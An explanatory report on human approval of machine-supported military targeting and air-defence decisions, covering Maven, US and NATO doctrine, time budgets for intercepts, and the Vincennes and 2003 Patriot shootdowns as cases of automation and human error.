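# When a Human Must Approve Machine-Supported Military Decisions Made Under Time Pressure and With Incomplete Information

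## What it means for a person to be in the loop

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person assessments, predictions or recommended actions, but does not carry out those actions. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, rank threats, match weapons to targets and plan supplies. The software often works faster than anyone can check its output, so commanders and lawmakers have to decide when a person must approve its recommendations, when they can relax that requirement, and when to hold fire. Most discussions of this question refer to a "loop", a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in which a person may or may not take part.

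In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the researcher Arthur Holland Michel compares these systems to navigation apps, which propose a route that the driver may ignore. The simplest military versions follow fixed rules. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and a user can check the calculation. Machine-learning versions derive their own rules from labelled examples. Such a program may classify an object as a missile because it resembles the missiles in its training data, and the user may be unable to tell which resemblance mattered.

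Outputs also differ in how much of the decision they contain. One program may only label a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another may identify a vehicle as an enemy tank with 85% confidence and recommend a strike with long-range artillery. The ICRC urges particular caution with software that recommends or predicts.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, and US Directive 3000.09 uses a similar definition. These definitions distinguish autonomous weapons from systems that only advise people, but the two can share most of their parts. For example, software that marks a tank for an analyst could also mark it for a missile.

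The gap narrows further when one program combines steps that people used to take separately. If the software identifies an object, picks a weapon and presents a finished plan, the person can only accept or refuse it, and Holland Michel argues that the choice is then whether to rely on the system. The ICRC warns of a human "rubber stamp". A person who confirms every proposal without examining any of them has no effect on what the weapons hit, so the outcome is the same as with an autonomous weapon, apart from a short delay.

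### One recommendation in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the main US targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In September 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at more than 100,000, double the January figure (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Allies are also buying it, and Poland signed a contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

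*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the fullest public description of the system. In *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, Army targeting officer Chabrier-Montijo (2023) describes how one headquarters used it. Together, the two sources let a reader follow a single recommendation from start to finish.

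Maven first collects data from many sources. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 of them in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Those that bear on a targeting decision include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents, and Maven puts them on one map. Image-recognition models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like an object they can detect, such as a missile launcher, a towed gun or a radar. An analyst accepts or rejects each detection, and developers use those decisions to improve the models.

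Next, staff check the detection against three documents the commander has already approved: a list of the targets most worth hitting, the standards a detection must meet to count as a target, and a table of which targets to attack, when and by what means. Detections that pass go into Target Workbench, a part of the program that holds them in order of priority. For a given target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or guns that could strike it. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

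*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a strike request that the chain of command approves inside the software. Maven then passes the target data and the fire order to the artillery's computer system, so nobody has to retype them, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). Drones or satellites watch the result. In a January 2023 exercise, Chabrier-Montijo writes, staff sent targets down this chain to an artillery brigade that fired live rounds in Nevada and to a B-52 that dropped live bombs in North Carolina.

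No one person in this chain is clearly the human in the loop. The commander set the criteria in advance, the analyst judged whether a shape in a picture was a launcher, and the approving officer decided whether to strike. That officer may have seen little beyond what the analyst and the software passed along.

The chain also needs far fewer people than it once did. Probasco found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS's analysts hold that Maven speeds up targeting with no loss of rigour. But the published comparison counts staff, not mistakes, and some of the people no longer involved might have caught a mistake.

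### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system does not take a specific action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the system acts unless the person stops it in time. People are out of the loop when nobody can approve or stop the specific action. The difference between being in the loop and on the loop is what happens when the person does nothing. No gun fires if the officer at the Maven screen walks away, but an automatic air-defence gun keeps firing if its supervisor does.

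The same machine can move between these positions. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a ship's last defence against incoming missiles, can fire by itself, but Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) note in *AI for Military Decision-Making* that crews enable this setting only under strict conditions and by a set protocol. Lack of time can also move a person out of the loop. In *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, Adrian Saxton (2026), who has worked for years in defence technology, describes the person out of the loop as having no time to step in. By that description, a supervisor with a stop button and half a second to use it is out of the loop, whatever their formal role. Saxton also identifies a stage before the loop begins, when people choose the data and shape the model.

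"In", "on" and "out" settle only who triggers the action. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a finer scheme. They split any task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out) and graded the automation of each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. For decisions and actions they used a scale of ten levels:

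| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program so determines |
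| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

"In the loop" ordinarily means level 5, and "on the loop" means level 6. Maven's level of automation varies by task. It gathers information almost automatically. Its models do the initial analysis, and people validate the labels. It ranks weapons for a person to choose from (level 3 or 4) and transmits the order once a person approves (level 5). Two systems can both be at level 5 for action but differ greatly in the steps before it. The approving officer may have watched the drone video for an hour in one system and read only a label and a confidence score in the other.

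### Why armed forces want a shorter cycle

The military had its own concept of a loop before the present debate. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides and acts. He argued that the side that completes the cycle faster acts on current information, while its opponent is still responding to a situation that has already changed. Rivalry adds to the pressure to decide quickly. An Australian defence statement quoted by Probasco and colleagues predicts that adversaries who adopt AI for command decisions will probably shorten their own cycle dramatically.

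Much of the delay comes from gathering and organising information rather than deciding. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The regular American cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours, and much of the work of listing targets is done in spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report, from one author's own observation, that General Tommy Franks was frustrated in Iraq in 2003 at waiting three or four days to hit targets that planners had already identified. Software that cuts this clerical work doesn't reduce the time people have to think, and could increase it.

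Commanders can also use the time they save to strike more targets. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. That is about one every 86 seconds, but the rate does not show how long anyone looked at each target, because staffs work in parallel and can check targets well before a war starts.

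Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each of them choosing or dismissing a target. If a cell of 20 people divides that work, with each person working alone and without a pause, each decision gets 72 seconds. If a second member of the cell also checks each decision, each person has 36 seconds to look at it. That is ample time to dismiss an empty field that the software has mistaken for a radar, but very little to find out who is inside a building.

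The ICRC argues that speed can endanger civilians when it prevents staff from weighing information from different sources. It cites US Army guidance from 2016 in support of "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing the tempo to reduce civilian casualties.

### What the image of the loop leaves out

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the image of a loop altogether. They trace it to control engineering, where sensors inform a controller, the controller moves a machine, and the sensors pick up the result. An operator added to that circuit is in a loop. They argue that most decision-support software has no such feedback, and that the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify what the human does. They coined "humanwashing", on the model of "greenwashing", for language that makes a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Saxton also suspects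 that people use the phrase "human in the loop" mainly to reassure.

The point about engineering applies less to targeting than to most decisions, because Maven does show the user pictures of the target, though only after the strike. The rest of the objection holds, because an officer can be in the loop by every definition and still have no way of knowing that the intelligence behind a target is out of date. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* notes that outdated intelligence reportedly caused the strike on a school at Minab, Iran.

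Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference covered by Breaking Defense that people and machines both make mistakes, and that the best team has a human who adds context and legal intent to the machine's fast processing. This is plausible, but pairing a person with a machine does not guarantee a better result. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and tended to occur where the AI alone was better than the person alone. An average over many kinds of task cannot predict how a trained targeting officer will do, but it is a reason not to assume that a human check always improves the result.

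Wilson and colleagues would replace the single label with questions about who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether their intervention has any effect. The ICRC sets similar conditions. Users should be able to understand an output, challenge it, and compare it with another source, and they should have time to deliberate. The loop terms are still useful for stating what happens if the person does nothing, and later sections use them only in that sense.

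### Four quantities

Whether requiring human approval helps depends on the time and information available, the machine's reliability, and the harm each kind of error would cause.

The time budget is the seconds or minutes left for a human decision once detection, processing and the weapon's flight time are subtracted. Holland Michel cites estimates that software could cut some targeting tasks from hours to minutes and others from minutes to seconds. This enlarges the budget if the commander keeps the same deadline, but not if the deadline also moves earlier. When the budget is too short for any real check, requiring human approval adds delay without adding judgement.

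Information matters separately from time, because a person with plenty of time but only the same information as the machine may have nothing to add. An information gap is a fact that bears on the decision but is missing, outdated, ambiguous, falsified or held somewhere the decision-maker cannot see it. Human approval is most useful when the person can close such a gap, for example by calling a unit near the target or pointing a second sensor at it.

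A machine's reliability can differ from its test score because it depends on the conditions of use. Probasco and colleagues warn that a model trained to recognise flooded buildings in Houston may not recognise them in Germany or Russia, and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told them that an algorithm had performed worse when the weather changed. An enemy who hides and deceives will reduce its performance further. The useful comparison is between the machine's error rate in the conditions of the day and that of a person who has the same few seconds.

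The two possible errors are striking the wrong target and failing to strike a real threat, and one can do much more harm than the other. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens list the consequences of outcomes, along with reliability, among the tests for deciding how much to automate. A crew that wrongly holds fire against an incoming missile may lose the ship. If a staff wrongly holds fire against a warehouse, it can often strike the next day, but it can't undo a strike on the wrong building.

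## How military doctrine handles decisions that must be made fast

Military doctrine is written guidance on how forces should plan and fight. The main public texts on choosing targets are the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which applies to all the US services, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). Both sort decisions mainly by how much time is available. US commanders must follow *Joint Publication 3-60* unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

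### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting means striking targets that staff selected, checked and scheduled in advance. Some have a fixed strike time, while others are "on call", meaning planners prepare the strike but launch it only when someone locates the target. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that staff found or chose too late for the planned cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. These include targets already on a list that nobody expected to be able to strike that day, and targets nobody had anticipated. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* classifies targeting as deliberate if there is time to add the target to the air tasking order, which is the schedule of aircraft missions, or to another plan.

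Deliberate targets pass through two checks. In vetting, intelligence staff check that the facts behind a proposed target are accurate and current. In validation, operations staff check that striking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when units may use force. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations and calls its own check on the intelligence "quality control". The commander or a delegate chairs NATO's validation board, which includes operations, intelligence and legal staff.

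The US manual on standards for developing a target is 230 pages long. According to *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), the manual warns in bold type that careless work can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to dynamic targets as to other targets, but accept that staff may know less about them before the strike. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Deciding whether there is enough requires judgement, and in dynamic targeting the people who decide have little time.

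### Who may call a target time-sensitive

A time-sensitive target is one that a commander has decided needs an immediate response because it is dangerous or will soon be out of reach. In US doctrine, only the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, can give a target this label. The land, air and sea component commanders can nominate targets. If the joint force commander rejects a nomination, the component commander can still treat the target as critical and ask the other services for quick help.

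NATO also allows only the commander of the joint task force to apply the label, and only to categories of target that the alliance's governing council has already approved. It advises commanders to keep the number of categories small, because priority means little if too many targets have it.

The label gives a target priority for sensors and aircraft, and it means the commander has accepted a higher risk to strike quickly. How much risk is acceptable depends on the war. The Joint Chiefs write that in a major campaign, a commander may accept more danger to civilians and friendly troops to hit weapons of mass destruction sooner. In a limited operation, the risk of civilian harm may require slower and more detailed coordination. NATO allows a commander to order an attack on a particularly dangerous target as soon as it is detected, provided the attack complies with the law of war.

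Commanders can do most of their thinking about time-sensitive targets in advance. The typical target is a mobile ballistic missile that the commander knows the enemy has but cannot locate. The commander can decide weeks ahead how to treat such missiles, leaving only the questions that depend on a missile's location until one appears.

A "sensitive" target, unlike a time-sensitive one, needs special caution or approval from a higher level, for political reasons or because of the harm a strike might cause. A missile site can be both if a strike is urgent but would probably harm more civilians than the rules allow. The short time available is then a reason to decide locally, but the risk to civilians is a reason to send the decision up the chain of command.

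### From find to assess

US forces carry out dynamic targeting in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO adds a step, "exploit", for taking advantage of the result. Suppose a drone records what may be a missile launcher leaving a tunnel.

In the find step, staff decide whether a detection is a planned target that has appeared, a new target that needs dynamic targeting, a target that can wait for the deliberate process, or not a target at all. If it isn't a target, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list of protected places. If they can't tell, they keep looking. When time is short, as with a launcher about to drive away, all these outcomes remain possible except waiting for the deliberate process.

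In the fix step, staff point sensors at the object to confirm its identity and exact position. They also estimate its window of vulnerability, which is how long forces will be able to strike it. That window limits the time for every later step. NATO commanders set the minimum evidence for identification in advance, and this may include data from several sensors, for example in a city. If a launcher will be gone in five minutes, staff may not have time to bring in a second sensor.

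Tracking means keeping the launcher in view until the strike is over. If the sensors lose it, staff usually have to fix its position again, and sometimes find it again. NATO also uses this step to observe the daily habits of civilians nearby. An hour of video can show people coming and going from a house beside the launcher, which a minute of video may miss.

Most of the remaining checks come in the fourth step, which is also called "target". Operations staff check that the launcher is a valid target under the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Others estimate the collateral damage (the expected harm to civilians and their property), choose a weapon, and make sure that no friendly forces are in the way. Someone with the required authority then approves or refuses the strike. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this step can take a long time, and let staff begin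 it during the earlier steps.

The fast version keeps both the legal check and the damage estimate, but they shrink because staff have less information to put into them. There is no scheduled board meeting for a surprise target, so someone with delegated authority has to validate it on the spot. Vetting is the check most at risk, since none of the six steps is devoted to it and the fourth begins with targets that someone has supposedly vetted already. For a launcher that nobody knew about an hour earlier, vetting has to rest mostly on the identification made in the fix step.

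For targets that went through the deliberate process, the six steps only confirm earlier decisions. This still matters because a building's use can change after it goes on a target list, as reportedly happened with one at Minab.

In the engage step, the crew must receive and understand the order. Staff keep checking the target's identity during the attack. NATO requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if they learn that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In practice they can do so only until they release a weapon that nobody can redirect.

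In the last step, staff make a first estimate of the damage. They don't usually recommend a second attack based on that estimate alone, but after a confirmed miss the commander may authorise one.

These steps can also merge. If the aircraft that finds the launcher is armed, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, and the Joint Chiefs then expect a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". A single aircraft can complete the whole sequence, which saves a great deal of time but means that fewer people outside the crew see the evidence before the weapon is released.

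Doctrine shortens review when time is short and seldom states a minimum time for it. The public account of the six steps requires staff to validate the target and estimate the damage, but sets no minimum time for either task. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the manual that US units use for this work, may contain more detailed rules, but its distribution is restricted.

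### Planning a mission in hours

US forces also have fast and slow processes for planning a whole mission, such as a raid or an evacuation. The Army's full version, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. Staff receive the mission, analyse it, develop several possible courses of action, test each against the enemy's likely responses, and compare the results. The commander then approves one, and the staff write the orders.

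The rapid decision-making and synchronization process starts from an order already in force. The commander and staff compare the situation with that order, determine whether a new decision is needed, develop a course of action, refine and validate it, and carry it out. They usually work on one option and look for one that is timely and good enough rather than the best available. This removes most of the formal comparison of alternatives, the step in which a staff would be most likely to notice that a slower option, or doing nothing, was better.

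Army doctrine protects some planning time, as a share of the time available rather than a fixed number of minutes. A headquarters should use no more than a third and leave the rest to the units below it. If a mission starts in twelve hours, the headquarters gets at most four hours and its subordinate units get at least eight. The rule leaves subordinates time to plan, but it also limits how long the headquarters can deliberate.

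Under the Marine Corps' rapid response planning process, a Marine expeditionary unit should be able to begin a mission within six hours of receiving the order. These units are forces of about 2,200 people who live aboard ships and respond to crises. They can meet the deadline because they have already written standard procedures for likely missions, such as evacuating an embassy, and rehearsed them before sailing. The deadline covers the whole process, which sets no minimum time for checking the plan.

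Software may shorten planning further. In March 2025 the Pentagon launched Thunderforge, a project that combines intelligence with data from battlefield sensors to speed up analysis for commanders. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that commanders keep the final authority over the use of weapons.

### Deciding in advance

Military doctrine deals with a lack of time mainly by moving decisions earlier. The Joint Chiefs say the key to success against time-sensitive targets is to do as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. One way to do this is pre-delegation, in which a senior commander authorizes a subordinate to act in defined circumstances without asking again when they arise.

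NATO commanders set out these permissions in a table. For each kind of time-sensitive target, it lists who may approve a strike, how much collateral damage they may accept, what the strike should achieve and how much risk is tolerable. NATO wants the authority to approve strikes held at the lowest practical level, although a commander may keep it for political reasons. A nation that contributes aircraft can refuse to let them take part, even after the NATO commander has approved the strike.

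Better information is another reason to delegate, besides speed. The Joint Chiefs want the authority to rest with the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the crew. A general far from the fighting may have more experience but know less about what is happening there.

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, distinguish between prior and real-time control in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. People exercise prior control by directing a system before a moral problem arises, and real-time control by directing it during the problem. Deciding early allows more time for thought, but the facts may change before anyone acts on the decision. Waiting can provide more facts but may leave only seconds to weigh them. The researchers recommend making moral decisions as early as possible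 and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

In the launcher example, a commander could spend days deciding how much risk to civilians would be justified to stop a missile attack on a city. But nobody can know days ahead whether a bus will be parked beside the launcher. Unless the advance permission requires someone to check for the bus before the strike, the extra time for thought does little to protect its passengers.

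Prior control also weakens as the permission broadens. van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a guided torpedo only carries out a decision people made when they launched it. They are less sure about a naval mine set to explode when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, or an unmanned vessel programmed to attack whatever it classifies as a threat. They find no clear line between a machine that carries out a decision and one that makes it. The distinction depends on how much freedom the machine has to interpret its instructions. Pre-delegating a decision to a machine instead of an officer moves people from in the loop to on the loop at best.

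Self-defence rules also settle part of the judgement in advance. Under the US Standing Rules of Engagement, a unit commander may use force against anyone who commits a hostile act or demonstrates hostile intent, without first asking headquarters. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" doesn't have to mean instantaneous. The rules define what kind of behaviour justifies a response, but the person on the scene still has to decide whether the behaviour they see qualifies.

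A hostile act is usually easier to recognize than hostile intent. A boat that fires on a ship has plainly attacked it. If the boat is only approaching fast and ignoring radio calls, its crew may be planning to ram the ship, or they may have a broken radio. Software that labels the boat "hostile" may be using the same speed and course that the officer can already see, in which case the label adds no evidence of the crew's intent.

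NATO places the different kinds of engagement on a continuum, with less outside review as the need to act becomes more immediate:

| Kind of engagement | What happens before forces act |
|---|---|
| Deliberate targeting | Staff check the intelligence, validate the target and put it on a list |
| Dynamic targeting | Staff complete any missing development, validation and ranking during the current operation |
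| Combat engagement | Forces apply the law of war and the rules of engagement themselves, because there is no time for either kind of targeting |
| Self-defence | A person judges what force is necessary and proportionate against an attack or an imminent attack |

Belgium formally objected to NATO's diagram of this continuum because the box for the law of armed conflict did not extend far enough over self-defence. Belgium holds that this law still applies when soldiers defend themselves. The law requires all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available.

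### The unpublished revision of 2026

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April. The Pentagon has not published the text, so the public knows it only through Bloomberg's report and other outlets' summaries of that report. Amoussou writes that under the existing rules a person starts each action, while the revision describes systems in which AI could start some steps under human supervision. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision followed several years of work and drew on lessons from different operations.

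Much depends on which steps the AI could start. A program that sends a drone back for a second look at a possible launcher starts the fix step and might well improve the evidence, but if a program starts the engage step, the person moves from in the loop to on the loop. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post from the software company SoftwareSeni, reads the doctrine the second way, describing a commander who supervises AI-generated recommendations and may have only seconds to veto them. The published summaries of Bloomberg's report don't establish whether the doctrine would let AI start the engage step.

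A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. This describes current tools, so the doctrine could still prepare for different ones. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that the speed of future wars and the progress of rivals may require the US military to use fully autonomous systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Amoussou's longer account has no such passage, so its report is weak evidence of what the doctrine contains.

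### Faster targeting in Europe

European forces also want to speed up. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, published in August 2026 by RUSI, a London defence research institute, cites a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds. If a legal adviser spent ten minutes on each target, reviewing a day's targets would take 500 hours, or about 42 advisers working twelve-hour shifts. An armed force that wants this many targets must hire many more reviewers, review each target more briefly, or clear some categories of target under rules approved in advance.

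RUSI recommends changing who holds authority as well as buying technology, and preparing commanders for decentralised decisions. It also recommends strong safeguards for civilians and a clear framework for human control of automated work. Allies would need to align their procedures, partly so that two of them don't strike the same target. Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect its sensors and weapons, but RUSI says that seamlessly connecting any sensor, decision-maker and weapon is still more a vision than a reality.

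RUSI attributes the pace of the 2026 strikes on Iran to decades of data accumulated from many sources. It notes that Israel builds "banks" of targets before a war and uses AI to track and update thousands of targets. European staffs could do the same in peacetime and spend days on each target without slowing the first strikes. They would still have to check that the facts in the bank were current shortly before each strike. A bank is less useful against mobile launchers, which staff can study in peacetime but have to locate on the day of the strike.

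## Missile and drone defence: how many seconds a person has

Air and missile defence is where armed forces most widely accept firing without a person approving each shot. An incoming missile can leave a crew too little time to check anything. The time a crew has depends on a few distances and speeds.

### A time budget for one ship

Suppose a warship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and an anti-ship missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The radar can't detect the missile until it comes over the horizon. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so they reach a little beyond the visible horizon. With the usual allowance for this, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres. The radar first sees the missile at the sum of the two horizon distances:

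4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6 km

Suppose also that the ship must destroy the missile 10 km away, with an interceptor that averages 600 metres per second and so needs about 17 seconds to get there. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes about 59 seconds to cover the 17.6 km between the horizon and the interception point. That leaves 42 seconds to detect the missile and decide whether to fire. A missile flying at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in about 20 seconds, which leaves 3 seconds.

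A person can use only part of this time. If the radar and software need 8 seconds to confirm the track and calculate a shot, the time budget against the slower missile is 34 seconds. Against the faster missile it is below zero, so the ship cannot intercept it at 10 km even if nobody has to approve the shot.

Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give times for each step of an engagement by Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile. Detection takes 20 seconds, the officer needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify the target, and choosing a launcher and loading the data takes another 20. Even the shortest total, 50 seconds, is more than the ship has, though Patriot is land-based and often used against much higher targets, which its radar can detect from further away.

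The deadline depends partly on how close the captain is willing to let the missile come. Intercepting it at 5 km instead of 10 extends the 3 seconds to about 17, but the faster missile is then less than 6 seconds from the ship, which leaves almost no time for a second attempt if the first one misses. A higher radar helps more. From an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the horizon distance to the same missile is about 235 km, and the 42 seconds become about 12 minutes, provided the radar can pick out such a small target and pass its position to the ship. A navy can therefore sometimes keep human approval by buying better sensors.

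An attacker can also use up the time by firing several missiles at once, which is called saturation. This threat is why the US Navy developed Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recalled in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the Navy knew its older weapons could not stop a large number of missiles arriving almost together. If one officer has to approve each interception separately, the missiles divide the same seconds between them:

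| Missile speed | Seconds for detection and decision | Seconds per missile if four arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 42 | 10.5 |
| 600 m/s | 13 | 3.2 |
| 900 m/s | 3 | 0.7 |

The officer could instead approve all four interceptions with one command. That saves time, but the officer no longer checks any missile individually. In practice, the officer is deciding whether to switch on an automatic mode.

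### What crews set in advance and what they can stop

The Phalanx, the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, has two main modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the program chooses the target, fires, and judges whether the target has been destroyed, though the crew can still prevent the gun from firing by setting "hold fire". Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy created such weapons to respond automatically, faster than humans can react. British ships also carry the Phalanx, and Watts tells Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that it can reportedly track six targets at once.

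Aegis covers a much larger area. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. According to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, crews enter rules in advance, known as doctrine, that determine how the system reacts to different threats. A rule could, for example, allow automatic fire only at objects that are low, fast and heading for the ship. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, notes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that both Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

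Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) criticises the automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a person can influence what it does. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the mode's logic to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among aircraft of all kinds, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army then came to rely on it.

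### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and its destruction.

The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. The cruiser's radar detected it almost immediately from 87 km away. The ship was already exchanging fire with small Iranian boats. One of its two main guns jammed, and a sharp turn to aim the other threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the battle. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters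 to Bandar Abbas.

About three minutes after the airliner took off, the sailor responsible for identification reported an F-14. Aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code, and his console had shown a military code. Investigators concluded that he had left his query equipment aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system never linked the military code to the airliner. It recorded only the code the control tower had assigned, on a channel that both civilian and military aircraft use.

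One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 37 km away, but waited. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, a sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's console correctly showed it climbing. Rogers's air defence adviser passed the report on without checking his own console, which also showed a climb. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time. Rogers turned the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

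Rogers had known about the aircraft for about 3 minutes 40 seconds. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. A minute is enough to read an altitude from a screen, but Rogers was concentrating on the boats, and the people he relied on had already decided what the aircraft was. Navy medical specialists suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect.

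A second approval did not help, because the task force commander, on another ship, relied on the same mistaken report. He had no usable live data link to check the identification. He agreed to the engagement and told *Vincennes* to warn the aircraft first. The warnings went unanswered. They didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to be listening to the emergency frequency.

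A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft and heard the report that it was an F-14. The frigate's captain judged it no threat, partly because of its course and because *Sides* had detected no radar emissions from it. But the captain made that judgement when the aircraft was not heading for *Sides* and the ship was not fighting off boats.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had settled the decision, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. Crowe's first public account had repeated the crew's mistake, saying that the aircraft was diving and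 outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The case supports better displays more clearly than automatic firing. Aegis had the correct altitude but could not identify aircraft types, as Crowe pointed out. An automatic rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have destroyed the airliner. Some research suggests that software might have prevented the attack if it had combined the data better. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that software development choices set the crew up to fail. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and the Navy later ran experiments on how crews make decisions under stress.

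### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to defend itself against such missiles, and it fired.

Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's sensor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and detected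 the F-18 instead.

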